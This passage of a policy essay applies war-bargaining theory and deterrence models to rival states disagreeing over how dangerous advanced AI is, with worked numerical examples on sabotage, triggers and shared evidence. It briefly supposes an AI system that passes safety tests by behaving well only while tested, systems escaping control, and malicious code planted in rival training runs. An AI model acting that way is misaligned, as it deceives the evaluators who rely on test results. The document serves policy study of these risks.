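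When a race and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes, the models do not predict which will happen. They also hold beliefs fixed, so neither side learns from the other's conduct. A real government might revise its estimate of the danger threshold if it saw a rival give up something valuable out of fear, which would move the two states into a different game.

Another difficulty is that Tan describes ruin as potentially unbounded, but the calculations need a finite loss. As that loss grows, the answer comes to depend almost entirely on *q*, the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will go ahead. A state that thinks its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's 85 percent safe would deploy almost anything if *q* were 70 percent and almost nothing if *q* were 60 percent, a difference too small for any intelligence service to detect.

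## Telling secret information apart from honest disagreement

When two governments disagree about the danger threshold, sharing evidence could end the dispute if one has test results that the other has never seen. But they have no new evidence to share if they already know the same facts and weigh them differently. Political scientists and economists have long argued over the same distinction in trying to explain war.

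### Why states that could settle go to war

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* quotes his remark that each of the opposing leaders expected victory, "a result which was obviously impossible". Blainey blamed this mutual optimism largely on national moods and a refusal to face facts.

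In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked whether clear-headed leaders could end up in the same position. War is costly, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon imagines two people dividing $100, who can instead pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each feels certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Unequal strength alone doesn't prevent a deal. The University of California's conflict research institute, IGCC (2025), points out that the likely winner should get better terms.

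Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might expect different results from the same war. Emotion may bias them, their analysts may draw different conclusions from complicated evidence, or each may have private information. Only private information fits the strict definition of rationality that Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. But private information can't explain a war by itself, because both sides would gain by sharing it and settling. Fearon argues that the desire for good terms stops them, because it gives each side a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

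Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 after a disagreement of this kind. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more, because it had much better spies and its reformed army was largely untested. Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia might have offered one if it had known how strong Japan was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had convinced them by revealing how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

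### Why two honest people should end up agreeing

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start with the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

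Each person treats the other's opinion as evidence. In Aumann's example, two people start out believing that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, one exchange might not be enough, but they could keep announcing revised estimates until they agreed.

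Washington and Beijing don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. If they did, they could settle their dispute about the danger threshold by announcing their estimates to each other, without opening any secret files. The theorem requires each side to believe that the other is reporting its estimate honestly and reasoning correctly. It also requires both to have started from the same beliefs, which they may not have done. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

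### Whether mutual optimism can cause a war

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use similar reasoning against Blainey. They describe a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, but Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so she can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or more. Bob can work this out too and will do the same, so a 5 can also at best tie. Each would then play only with a 6, and since that guarantees a tie and a fee, nobody plays.

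Fey and Ramsay conclude that two rational leaders who both want to fight should each realize that they have misjudged something. If they had a hotline, at least one would call with an offer the other would accept. The result holds even if leaders ignore some unwelcome news, but it assumes that war needs the consent of both sides, so that either can choose a settlement instead.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reject that assumption. In their example, a war is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, and the available settlement gives one side only a fifth. That side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose the settlement anyway. Slantchev and Tarar argue that people can refuse a bad trade and leave things as they are, but a state can't refuse a war its rival is determined to start.

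In their account, optimism leads to war because it makes states demand more in bargaining. Suppose a state's rival is equally likely to have a 75 percent or a 25 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. An offer that a strong rival would accept leaves the state with 35 percent of the prize. A low offer leaves it with 85 percent if the rival is weak, but a strong rival would reject the offer and fight a war worth only 15 percent to the state. The low offer is therefore worth 50 percent on average, so the state makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

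Part of this dispute is about what counts as optimism. When a strong rival rejects the low offer, the state that made it learns its rival's strength and would now prefer to settle, so Fey and Ramsay say that optimism can't have caused the war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with more than two possible levels of strength, the state may still be too optimistic to make an adequate offer, even after a refusal. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay maintain that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for one.

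The AI case looks more like the one Slantchev and Tarar describe. If State A is running a system that State B considers deadly, negotiating doesn't make B safe, because the system keeps running during the talks. Slantchev and Tarar show that a satisfied state that could always prolong negotiations would never concede anything, and B might fear that A will stall in this way. Still, A should consider what it can learn from B's conduct, as Alice does with Bob. If B prepares an attack despite the losses it would suffer, it probably believes its own warnings, and it may know something that A doesn't.

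### Starting from different beliefs

Some political scientists drop the assumption that rational states start from the same beliefs. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model two nations that bargain while they fight and disagree from the outset about who would eventually win. They find that later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. One plausible reason is that a long war gives both sides more evidence about their relative strength.

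Fey and Ramsay objected that letting states start with different beliefs needlessly departs from the usual assumption that they start with the same ones. Smith and Stam (2006) answered in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that it is a useful way to study how rational opponents with different beliefs might settle. Fey and Ramsay's own proof allows for war if starting beliefs differ enough, but they complain that the approach doesn't explain where the differences come from. A theory that lets states start with any beliefs can account for almost any war.

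Different starting beliefs are easier to explain for AI because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. One adviser may start from the fact that engineers have learned to manage most dangerous machines, and another from the fact that less capable species have rarely controlled more capable ones. Both facts are public, so the two advisers could exchange every document they have and still give different estimates of the danger threshold.

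### Optimism about keeping control

Blainey wrote about leaders who disagreed over which of them would win a war. A permissive state is instead optimistic that its operators can keep control of an AI system, and a cautious state doesn't share that optimism. If two permissive states each expected to control their own systems, both could be right.

If the more optimistic state is wrong about the danger of AI, both sides lose. The cautious state therefore wants its rival to find out about a real danger in time, and the rival would want to know. This should make honest discussion easier than it is before a war, when one side's overconfidence helps its enemy, who has no reason to correct it. But in a war, an overconfident government can learn from each battle and still sue for peace if it is losing. With AI, the first conclusive evidence that a state can't control its system might be a catastrophe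 that nobody can reverse.

In Fearon's example, optimism on both sides leaves no split that both would accept, but A and B's disagreement leaves room for a bargain because B fears the system far more than A values it. Optimism of Blainey's kind could still narrow the range of possible bargains if it concerned sabotage. If B became certain that an attack would succeed, the most it would pay A to stop would fall from 28.8 to 15, the cost of the attack. An undated forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It argues that private information creates a significant risk of war, but that promises states can't be trusted to keep create an even greater risk.

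### How far shared evidence narrows the gap

Suppose a cautious state sees a 50 percent chance that a new system would escape control, and a permissive state sees a 10 percent chance. Secret information could explain the whole gap. Both states might have started at 50 percent, and then the permissive state ran private tests whose results were nine times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If it shared those results and the cautious state believed them, both would be at 10 percent.

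The gap might instead come from different starting beliefs, with neither state holding secret information. Suppose both states then see a new test result that is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Each state divides its odds of danger by four. The cautious state's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, which lowers its probability of danger from 50 percent to 20 percent. The permissive state's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:36, which lowers its probability from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 17.

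| | Cautious state's fear | Permissive state's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| After sharing secret results that explain the whole gap | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| After one new result, if starting beliefs differ | 20 percent | 2.7 percent |
| After two such results | 5.9 percent | 0.7 percent |
| After three such results | 1.5 percent | 0.2 percent |

A reassuring test result can therefore create a conflict. If both states tolerate a 5 percent risk, neither would run the system before the new test. After one such result, the permissive state would run it while the cautious state still objected. It would take three independent results of that strength to bring both states' estimates below 5 percent. No warning could change the estimate of a government that initially put the risk at zero.

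These figures assume the two states agree on how much a test result means. The cautious state may think that a dangerous system would recognize the test and behave well until it was over. If it expects such a system to pass as often as a safe one, the new result leaves its estimate of the risk at 50 percent. The permissive state's estimate still falls to 2.7 percent, so the gap widens. More results of the same kind wouldn't narrow the gap, but a test that a deceptive system couldn't easily pass might.

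If experts with access to the same information disagree about as much as the two states do, secret information is probably not the main cause of the states' disagreement. Asking each state in advance which result would change its estimate, and by how much, would also help. A state that names a result and then revises its estimate after seeing it was probably missing information. If a state can't name one, further disclosure is unlikely to help. Joint testing would give both states a chance to see whether their estimates change.

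### Evidence that favors whoever presents it

The leading state in the AI race benefits if its rival believes its systems are safe, so it has reason to publish the tests a system passed and withhold the others. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 80 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent of the time. An honestly reported pass is then four times as likely if the system is safe. But if the more cautious rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader would report a pass whatever happened, it expects to hear of a pass 90 percent of the time if the system is safe and 60 percent of the time if it is dangerous. The report is then only 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe, so the rival lowers its estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous from 50 to 40 percent, instead of to 20. The leader knows its test was honest and lowers its own estimate from 10 to 2.7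 percent. The gap between their estimates narrows only from 40 to about 37 percentage points.

The laggard's warnings are just as easy to dismiss, because the laggard gains time to catch up if the leader slows down. Fearon shows that if a statement carries no penalty and might win concessions, a state has reason to make it whether or not it is true, so its rival learns nothing from hearing it. On July 18, 1914, the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but German leaders took little notice.

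Disclosing secret evidence would make both sides more believable, but it is risky, as it was for Japan in 1904. Complete safety evidence would show a rival how capable the system is and how its operators monitor it, which could help the rival catch up or steal the system. The laggard's best evidence might come from spies inside the leader's laboratories, and revealing it would expose them.

Fearon's alternative is for a state to back up its words with actions that an insincere state would not take, such as mobilizing troops. But the most convincing actions often create a real risk of war. A state that sabotaged a small facility to prove its fear was genuine might prove this and still provoke retaliation. Giving up something of its own would be safer. The leader could delay a profitable release to allow more testing, and the laggard could halt its most advanced project, although it may have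 nothing at the disputed level to give up.

### Whether faster development would clear up the ambiguity

Another proposed remedy is to get through the uncertain period quickly. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate the effects of speed in separate essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals' systems can do or where their rivals' red lines are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

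Kreps thinks faster development could reduce this danger if rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. AGI itself might then help by simulating crises to forecast the effects of sanctions or the chance of escalation, which could give rivals a common picture of where their actions might lead. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

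Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considers speed itself a danger. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, outside testing before a release usually lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage also fears that a state might strike first if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War rivals had years to work out how to deter and reassure each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

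Kreps's remedy suits disputes about how capable a project already is, which better information could settle. But the published test results would settle those disputes at any speed of development, and competitive pressure may make companies and governments less willing to publish such results. Where the two states disagree about the danger threshold itself, faster development brings A's project into the disputed zone sooner and leaves less time to gather evidence about its safety. Shared simulations wouldn't solve this, because they require a system that B may already consider too dangerous to run.

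The two essays also assume very different timetables. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long ambiguous period. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and progress since then fits that forecast better. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short at any pace, so hurrying through it would save little time and further reduce the short time available for safety testing.

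## Judging whether the more cautious state's limit prevails

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a state can lose its AI project if any rival becomes alarmed. Taken literally, this means State A would have to stop at State B's line of 71.8 instead of its own line of 83.6.

But a state may find a risk unacceptable and still not attack. B halts its own work at a 5 percent risk because it loses little by halting. It would lose 15 units by sabotaging A's project, so it attacks only if it puts the risk above 25 percent. B estimates that the risk reaches 25 percent at about level 76.6. Between levels 71.8 and 76.6, B thinks A's system is too dangerous to run but would only protest.

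### Calculating the enforced limit

The enforced limit is the level above which a rival would attack. Sabotage removes 60 percent of the risk of losing 100, so if it costs B *c* units, B attacks once it puts the risk above *c* / 60. With B's estimate of the danger threshold, that gives:

enforced limit = 80 + 5 × Φ⁻¹(*c* / 60)

Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

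| Cost to B of attacking | Risk above which B attacks | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 percent | 71.8 |
| 15 | 25 percent | 76.6 |
| 30 | 50 percent | 80.0 |
| 45 | 75 percent | 83.4 |
| More than 60 | B never attacks | None |

The claim that the more cautious state's limit prevails is literally true only if B would lose about 3 units by attacking, a small fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If B would lose 45 units, the enforced limit is almost the same as A's own. Above about 46 units, B's threat makes no difference, because A would stop at 83.6 before B was ready to attack.

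The effectiveness of sabotage matters as much as its cost. If an attack costing 15 removed only 30 percent of the risk, the limit would rise to 80. If it removed less than 15 percent, B would never attack. A may carry on even above the limit, because the threat of losing the project is not enough by itself to deter it.

To hold A to any limit below A's own, B needs:

- sight of the project, so that it knows roughly what level A has reached
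- means to stop it
- willingness to bear A's retaliation
- a rival that believes B has the other three

If only A's belief is missing, B attacks at the same level as before, but the attack takes A by surprise.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage would mostly cause delay, because a state could rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotaging data centers does not stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips. Those improvements could eventually let a state pass today's frontier without a large data center for rivals to attack.

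Cyberattacks may not do enough damage either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers, and they expect AI projects to use their own systems to find and fix weaknesses. That could leave missiles as the only option. Mazarr doubts that even missiles would be enough, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

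Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI development is currently an easy target. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs to stay competitive.

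In a later review of the argument, Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and cable-cutting by hired criminals, followed by assassinations, missile strikes and finally nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could set American AI back by years. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe methods than the mild ones. In the example, the attacks that would remove most of the risk would also have the worst consequences for B.

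The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage only to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. For B, the value of a delay depends on how much safer A's system becomes in the meantime. If a successful attack only delays the system and engineers use the time to halve the risk, an attack removes 30 percent of the risk on average, and the enforced limit is 80. If engineers cut the risk by a quarter or less, B has no reason to attack at any level.

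Some forms of interference would not help a state that fears loss of control. Wildeford and Delaney note that China might steal an American model to avoid falling behind, which would reduce the danger of American domination. But two states would then be running a system that the more cautious state thinks could escape. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States distrust its own models by planting malicious code in American training runs, or by claiming to have done so. If the code was real, it might also make the model harder to control.

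### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A state that threatens sabotage must also expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Americans who expect them to think this way would treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

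Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics judge sabotage by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back, so it must know who attacked and have weapons that survive the attack. A state that sabotages an AI project acts before it is harmed, so it doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a developer who would never find out who was responsible.

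They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But this example also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid, it probably protects American data centers too.

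Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program has a similar weakness. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking it was far less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be.

Their case for gradual escalation is stronger. Suppose B had a milder option that cost 1 unit and removed 10 percent of the risk. B would use this option once it estimated the risk at more than 10 percent, which happens at about level 73.6, well before resorting to full sabotage. The milder attack would leave most of the danger in place, but A would have less reason to dismiss B's next warning.

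Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different objection from Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, who argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage could still slow a determined state by forcing it to spend money on protection. The threat could also steer that state away from the riskiest methods, above all letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

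However, A could raise the enforced limit by protecting its AI industry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to deter conflict, and Mazarr proposes to disperse, conceal and defend it. If A did this, an attack would be harder for B to carry out and would achieve less. A war over A's project would become less likely, but B would also lose its means of holding A below 83.6.

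Mazarr also warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. B may attack early if it foresees this, and if it doesn't, its threat will fail when B needs it most. At A's stopping line of 83.6, B would put the risk at 76 percent, so sabotage would avert a loss of about 46 while causing a loss of 15. If B were sure that A would go that far, and that B was about to lose its last chance to intervene, it would have reason to attack at any level, even below its own stopping line.

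Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to attack. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the absolute probability of war is low, but that attacks are relatively more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. If so, a cautious state would be more likely to impose its limit when it was ahead, although a state protecting a monopoly might attack without fearing a loss of control over AI.

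### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each estimates the step's value with some error. Even if the errors are unbiased, the group acts too often, because the member with the most favorable estimate decides for everyone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, saying that a few "could do little harm", and they multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

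Let *V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors. With *N* members making independent errors, the chance that at least one of them mistakes a harmful step for a good one is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 16 percent for one member, 29 percent for two and about 50 percent for four.

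The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto in the United Nations Security Council. States with advanced AI can both build systems and attack them. The least worried state therefore decides whether anyone builds a dangerous system, and the most worried state decides whether anyone attacks it, if that state can bear the consequences.

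So states can act on estimates that are too high or too low. If the danger threshold were actually 75, A could run a system at 76 and cause a catastrophe while B was still only protesting. If it were actually 100, B would attack a harmless system at 77 and might start a war. If sabotage had no drawbacks and always worked, B could prevent the catastrophe, but the two states would then give up every system that either wrongly feared.

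One remedy is for each state to remember that its estimate decides the matter only if it is the extreme one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a simple case with two members, each should act only if it estimates the value of the step at more than 0.54, rather than above zero. With four members, the figure rises to 1. A should likewise ask how dangerous level 78 probably is, given that A is the more optimistic state, and B should ask the same given that it is the more pessimistic. Both corrections would narrow the disputed zone.

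*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculations needed to avoid it, and suggest simpler rules, such as a majority vote among those able to act. Because A and B disagree, a vote between them would end in a tie. Letting each country follow its own laws wouldn't help either, because the most enthusiastic country would be the most likely to permit the step.

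The model fits rival states imperfectly. State A keeps all the benefits of its system and State B gets none, so they might disagree about running it even if neither has made an error. Their scientists also read much of the same research, so the two governments could make the same mistake. A second opinion then gives less protection than the formula for independent errors implies.

### Whether a state would exaggerate its caution

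If a frightened state can hold its rival back, a state that wants time to catch up has a reason to appear frightened. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think this explains China's interest in international limits on AI. They argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement. A government that accepted their argument would ignore Chinese warnings, even sincere ones.

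Exaggeration can work if an attack would do enough harm. Suppose an attack would do A 20 units of damage beyond the loss of its project, and B warns that it will attack at level 74. A expects to gain about 4.5 by running the system, so it stops if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of an attack. B is bluffing, because at level 74 it puts the risk at only 11.5 percent, and attacking would avert a loss of 6.9 but cause B a loss of 15.

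If A calls the bluff and runs the system at 74, and nothing happens, its officials may wrongly conclude that B was never afraid. They may then continue to 77, where B puts the risk at 27 percent and attacks. B was also afraid at 74, but its threat to attack at that level was empty. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might mistakenly dismiss a real one.

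A state that is far behind can exaggerate the danger more easily, because its own systems can still be below the limit it claims. If B claimed that the danger began at 65, A could ask why B was still running systems at 70.

### Adding a third state

A more cautious third state lowers the enforced limit only if it would lose little enough by attacking. Suppose State C places the danger threshold at 75, with a standard deviation of 5, and would gain as much as B from successful sabotage. Its stopping line is 66.8. If C would lose 45 by attacking, it waits until level 78.4, and B still sets the limit at 76.6. If C would lose only 15, it attacks at 71.6, just below B's own stopping line. B could then be attacked over a project it considers safe.

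Russia might be such a state. Delaney suggests it has more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it can't otherwise compete in AI. It also has few advanced projects of its own for the United States to sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

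A third state identical to B could make an attack less likely, because B and the third state would each prefer that the other carry it out. At level 78, B gains 5.7 by sabotaging A's project but 20.7 if the third state does it. The two could agree on who should act. If they can't coordinate, and each attacks just often enough to leave the other indifferent between attacking and waiting, the chance that neither attacks is about 52 percent, whereas B alone would certainly attack.

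Suppose the third state is as permissive as A and runs a similar system, and that either system alone would carry the whole risk. B would then have to stop both projects. It would lose 30 by sabotaging them, with only a 36 percent chance of stopping both, so it would attack only above level 84.8. The two permissive states would stop at 83.6 anyway, so B's threat would not restrain them.

Involving more states also makes it harder for A to know who attacked it. Sabotage can deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but retaliation requires a target. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. If C sabotaged A's project and made it look like B's work, A might retaliate against B even though B had decided to do nothing at that level of AI capability.

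## Deciding what would justify acting against a rival's project

State B would attack once A's project passed about level 76.6, but B's officials cannot measure the level directly. They see chip purchases, construction sites, published test scores and their spies' reports. Before B can make a believable threat, it must decide which of these observations would justify preventive action, meaning sabotage or an attack to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. An observation that a state treats this way is a trigger, which writers on deterrence usually call a red line.

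### What a usable trigger requires

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the sabotage regime proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Slightly simplified, its conditions are:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
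2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The first three test whether a trigger comes before the danger, is visible from outside and is simple enough to explain to a rival. MIRI considers the lack of such red lines the proposal's main weakness. The last four concern the threat.

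It is easy to find a trigger for action that comes before the danger in the case of nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one. Two governments can accept that figure even if they disagree about almost everything else.

With AI, whether a trigger comes early enough depends on where the danger threshold lies, and A and B disagree about that. Suppose AI systems can do all AI research by themselves once they reach level 80 on the invented scale. A puts the risk at that level at 2.3 percent, so it would consider a trigger there early. B puts the risk at 50 percent and would want to act well before then. If B moved the trigger down to 72, A would regard the new trigger as a ban on harmless work.

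### Four candidate triggers

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. He considers this the most credible path to superintelligence, and expects it to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. MIRI objects that a state waiting for this would be reacting as late as possible, and that a company might get from ordinary AI programmers to a decisive weapon too quickly for any rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that proved too short, they think inspections could support an earlier red line.

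Automation also has no obvious starting date. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps too small to justify a response individually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of automation may already be under way, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Zhipu wants a "fully self-training" model, but an intelligence officer would struggle to say when the company had one.

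A dangerous-capability result, such as a model passing an expert-level test in virology or hacking, is easier to define. But developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a model that fails the test might become dangerous later, because further training and added tools can make a finished model considerably stronger. Progress is also broad, so a company trying only to build a better programming assistant could also make it better at AI research and set off the trigger by accident.

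Foreign governments learn about such results late. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) found that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese AI models, weeks or months after the models' release, and urged it to publish such assessments within 72 hours. Anyone can download many of these models, whereas a model still in training is much harder to examine. Remler also wants Washington to ask whether Chinese systems have crossed specific capability thresholds, rather than how far they trail American ones. A trigger needs an absolute standard of that kind, although Remler's thresholds mostly concern what China could do with AI it controls.

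A project's computing power is the easiest of the four to see from outside. MIRI would put the red line here, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. But computing power is a poor guide to capability, as Anthropic's disclosures showed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, adds the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed far less infrastructure than their American competitors. A limit low enough to catch such projects would also stop a lot of harmless work.

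Refusal of inspection is a different kind of trigger because it concerns a state's behavior rather than its systems' capabilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the threat needs a red line that states can monitor, and they can't monitor it without inspections. Making refusal a red line would avoid this circularity, because both sides would know when a state had refused.

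A rival's refusal to allow inspections is weak evidence of danger, because it might refuse even if its project is harmless, to keep inspectors from stealing its methods. Suppose state B thinks state A's project is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and expects A to refuse 80 percent of the time if the project is dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it is harmless. A refusal then raises B's estimate of the chance of danger only from 50 to 57 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival would amply confirm its belligerent intentions if it also fortified its projects and ignored milder sabotage.

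Treating obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons can lead to serious mistakes. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and American officials concluded that it was hiding something. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Their leader, Charles Duelfer, reported that Saddam Hussein had kept up the ambiguity about whether he had such weapons partly to deter Iran.

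Agreement on the facts would not make these triggers clear. In each row of the table, A and B see the same thing.

| What both states see | A's likely reading | B's likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do nearly all of A's AI research | Faster progress, still well short of danger | Perhaps the last chance to intervene |
| A's model passes an expert hacking test | A valuable tool that needs good security | A system that could break out of its own controls |
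| A doubles the computing power of its largest project | More capacity for customers and research | A jump across the whole disputed zone |
| A refuses an inspection | Protection against a competitor's spies | Concealment of a deadly project |

### False alarms and missed alarms

A state risks attacking a harmless project if it acts on weak evidence, and missing a dangerous one if it waits for strong evidence. In Arnold's examples, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also overlook a powerful new model design and fail to respond.

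Suppose B thinks A's project is equally likely to be at level 70 or level 78. By B's estimates, sabotage at 78 would leave B 5.7 better off, as before. At 70 the risk is only 2.3 percent, so sabotage would leave B 13.6 worse off. B's intelligence service estimates the level with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, and B sabotages the project whenever the estimate exceeds a cutoff it has chosen.

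| B attacks if the estimate exceeds | False alarms when A is at 70 | Missed alarms when A is at 78 | B's average gain from this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 31 percent | 7 percent | 0.5 |
| 74 | 16 percent | 16 percent | 1.3 |
| 76 | 7 percent | 31 percent | 1.5 |
| 78 | 2 percent | 50 percent | 1.3 |

B does best with a trigger near 76, even though it will then miss nearly a third of the projects it would want to stop. The best trigger is lower when B has more to lose from a catastrophe. If B would lose 200 instead of 100, the best trigger is about 72.5, and B attacks a harmless project 27 percent of the time.

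Better intelligence reduces both false alarms and missed threats. If the typical error were 2 points instead of 4, B could set its trigger at 74.4, with about 1 percent false alarms and 4 percent missed threats. But A and B would still disagree about what counts as a false alarm. With a trigger at 76 and the original error, B believes that about one attack in eleven hits a project it should have left alone. A believes that every attack does, because it considers level 78 safe as well. Establishing A's exact level after an attack would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

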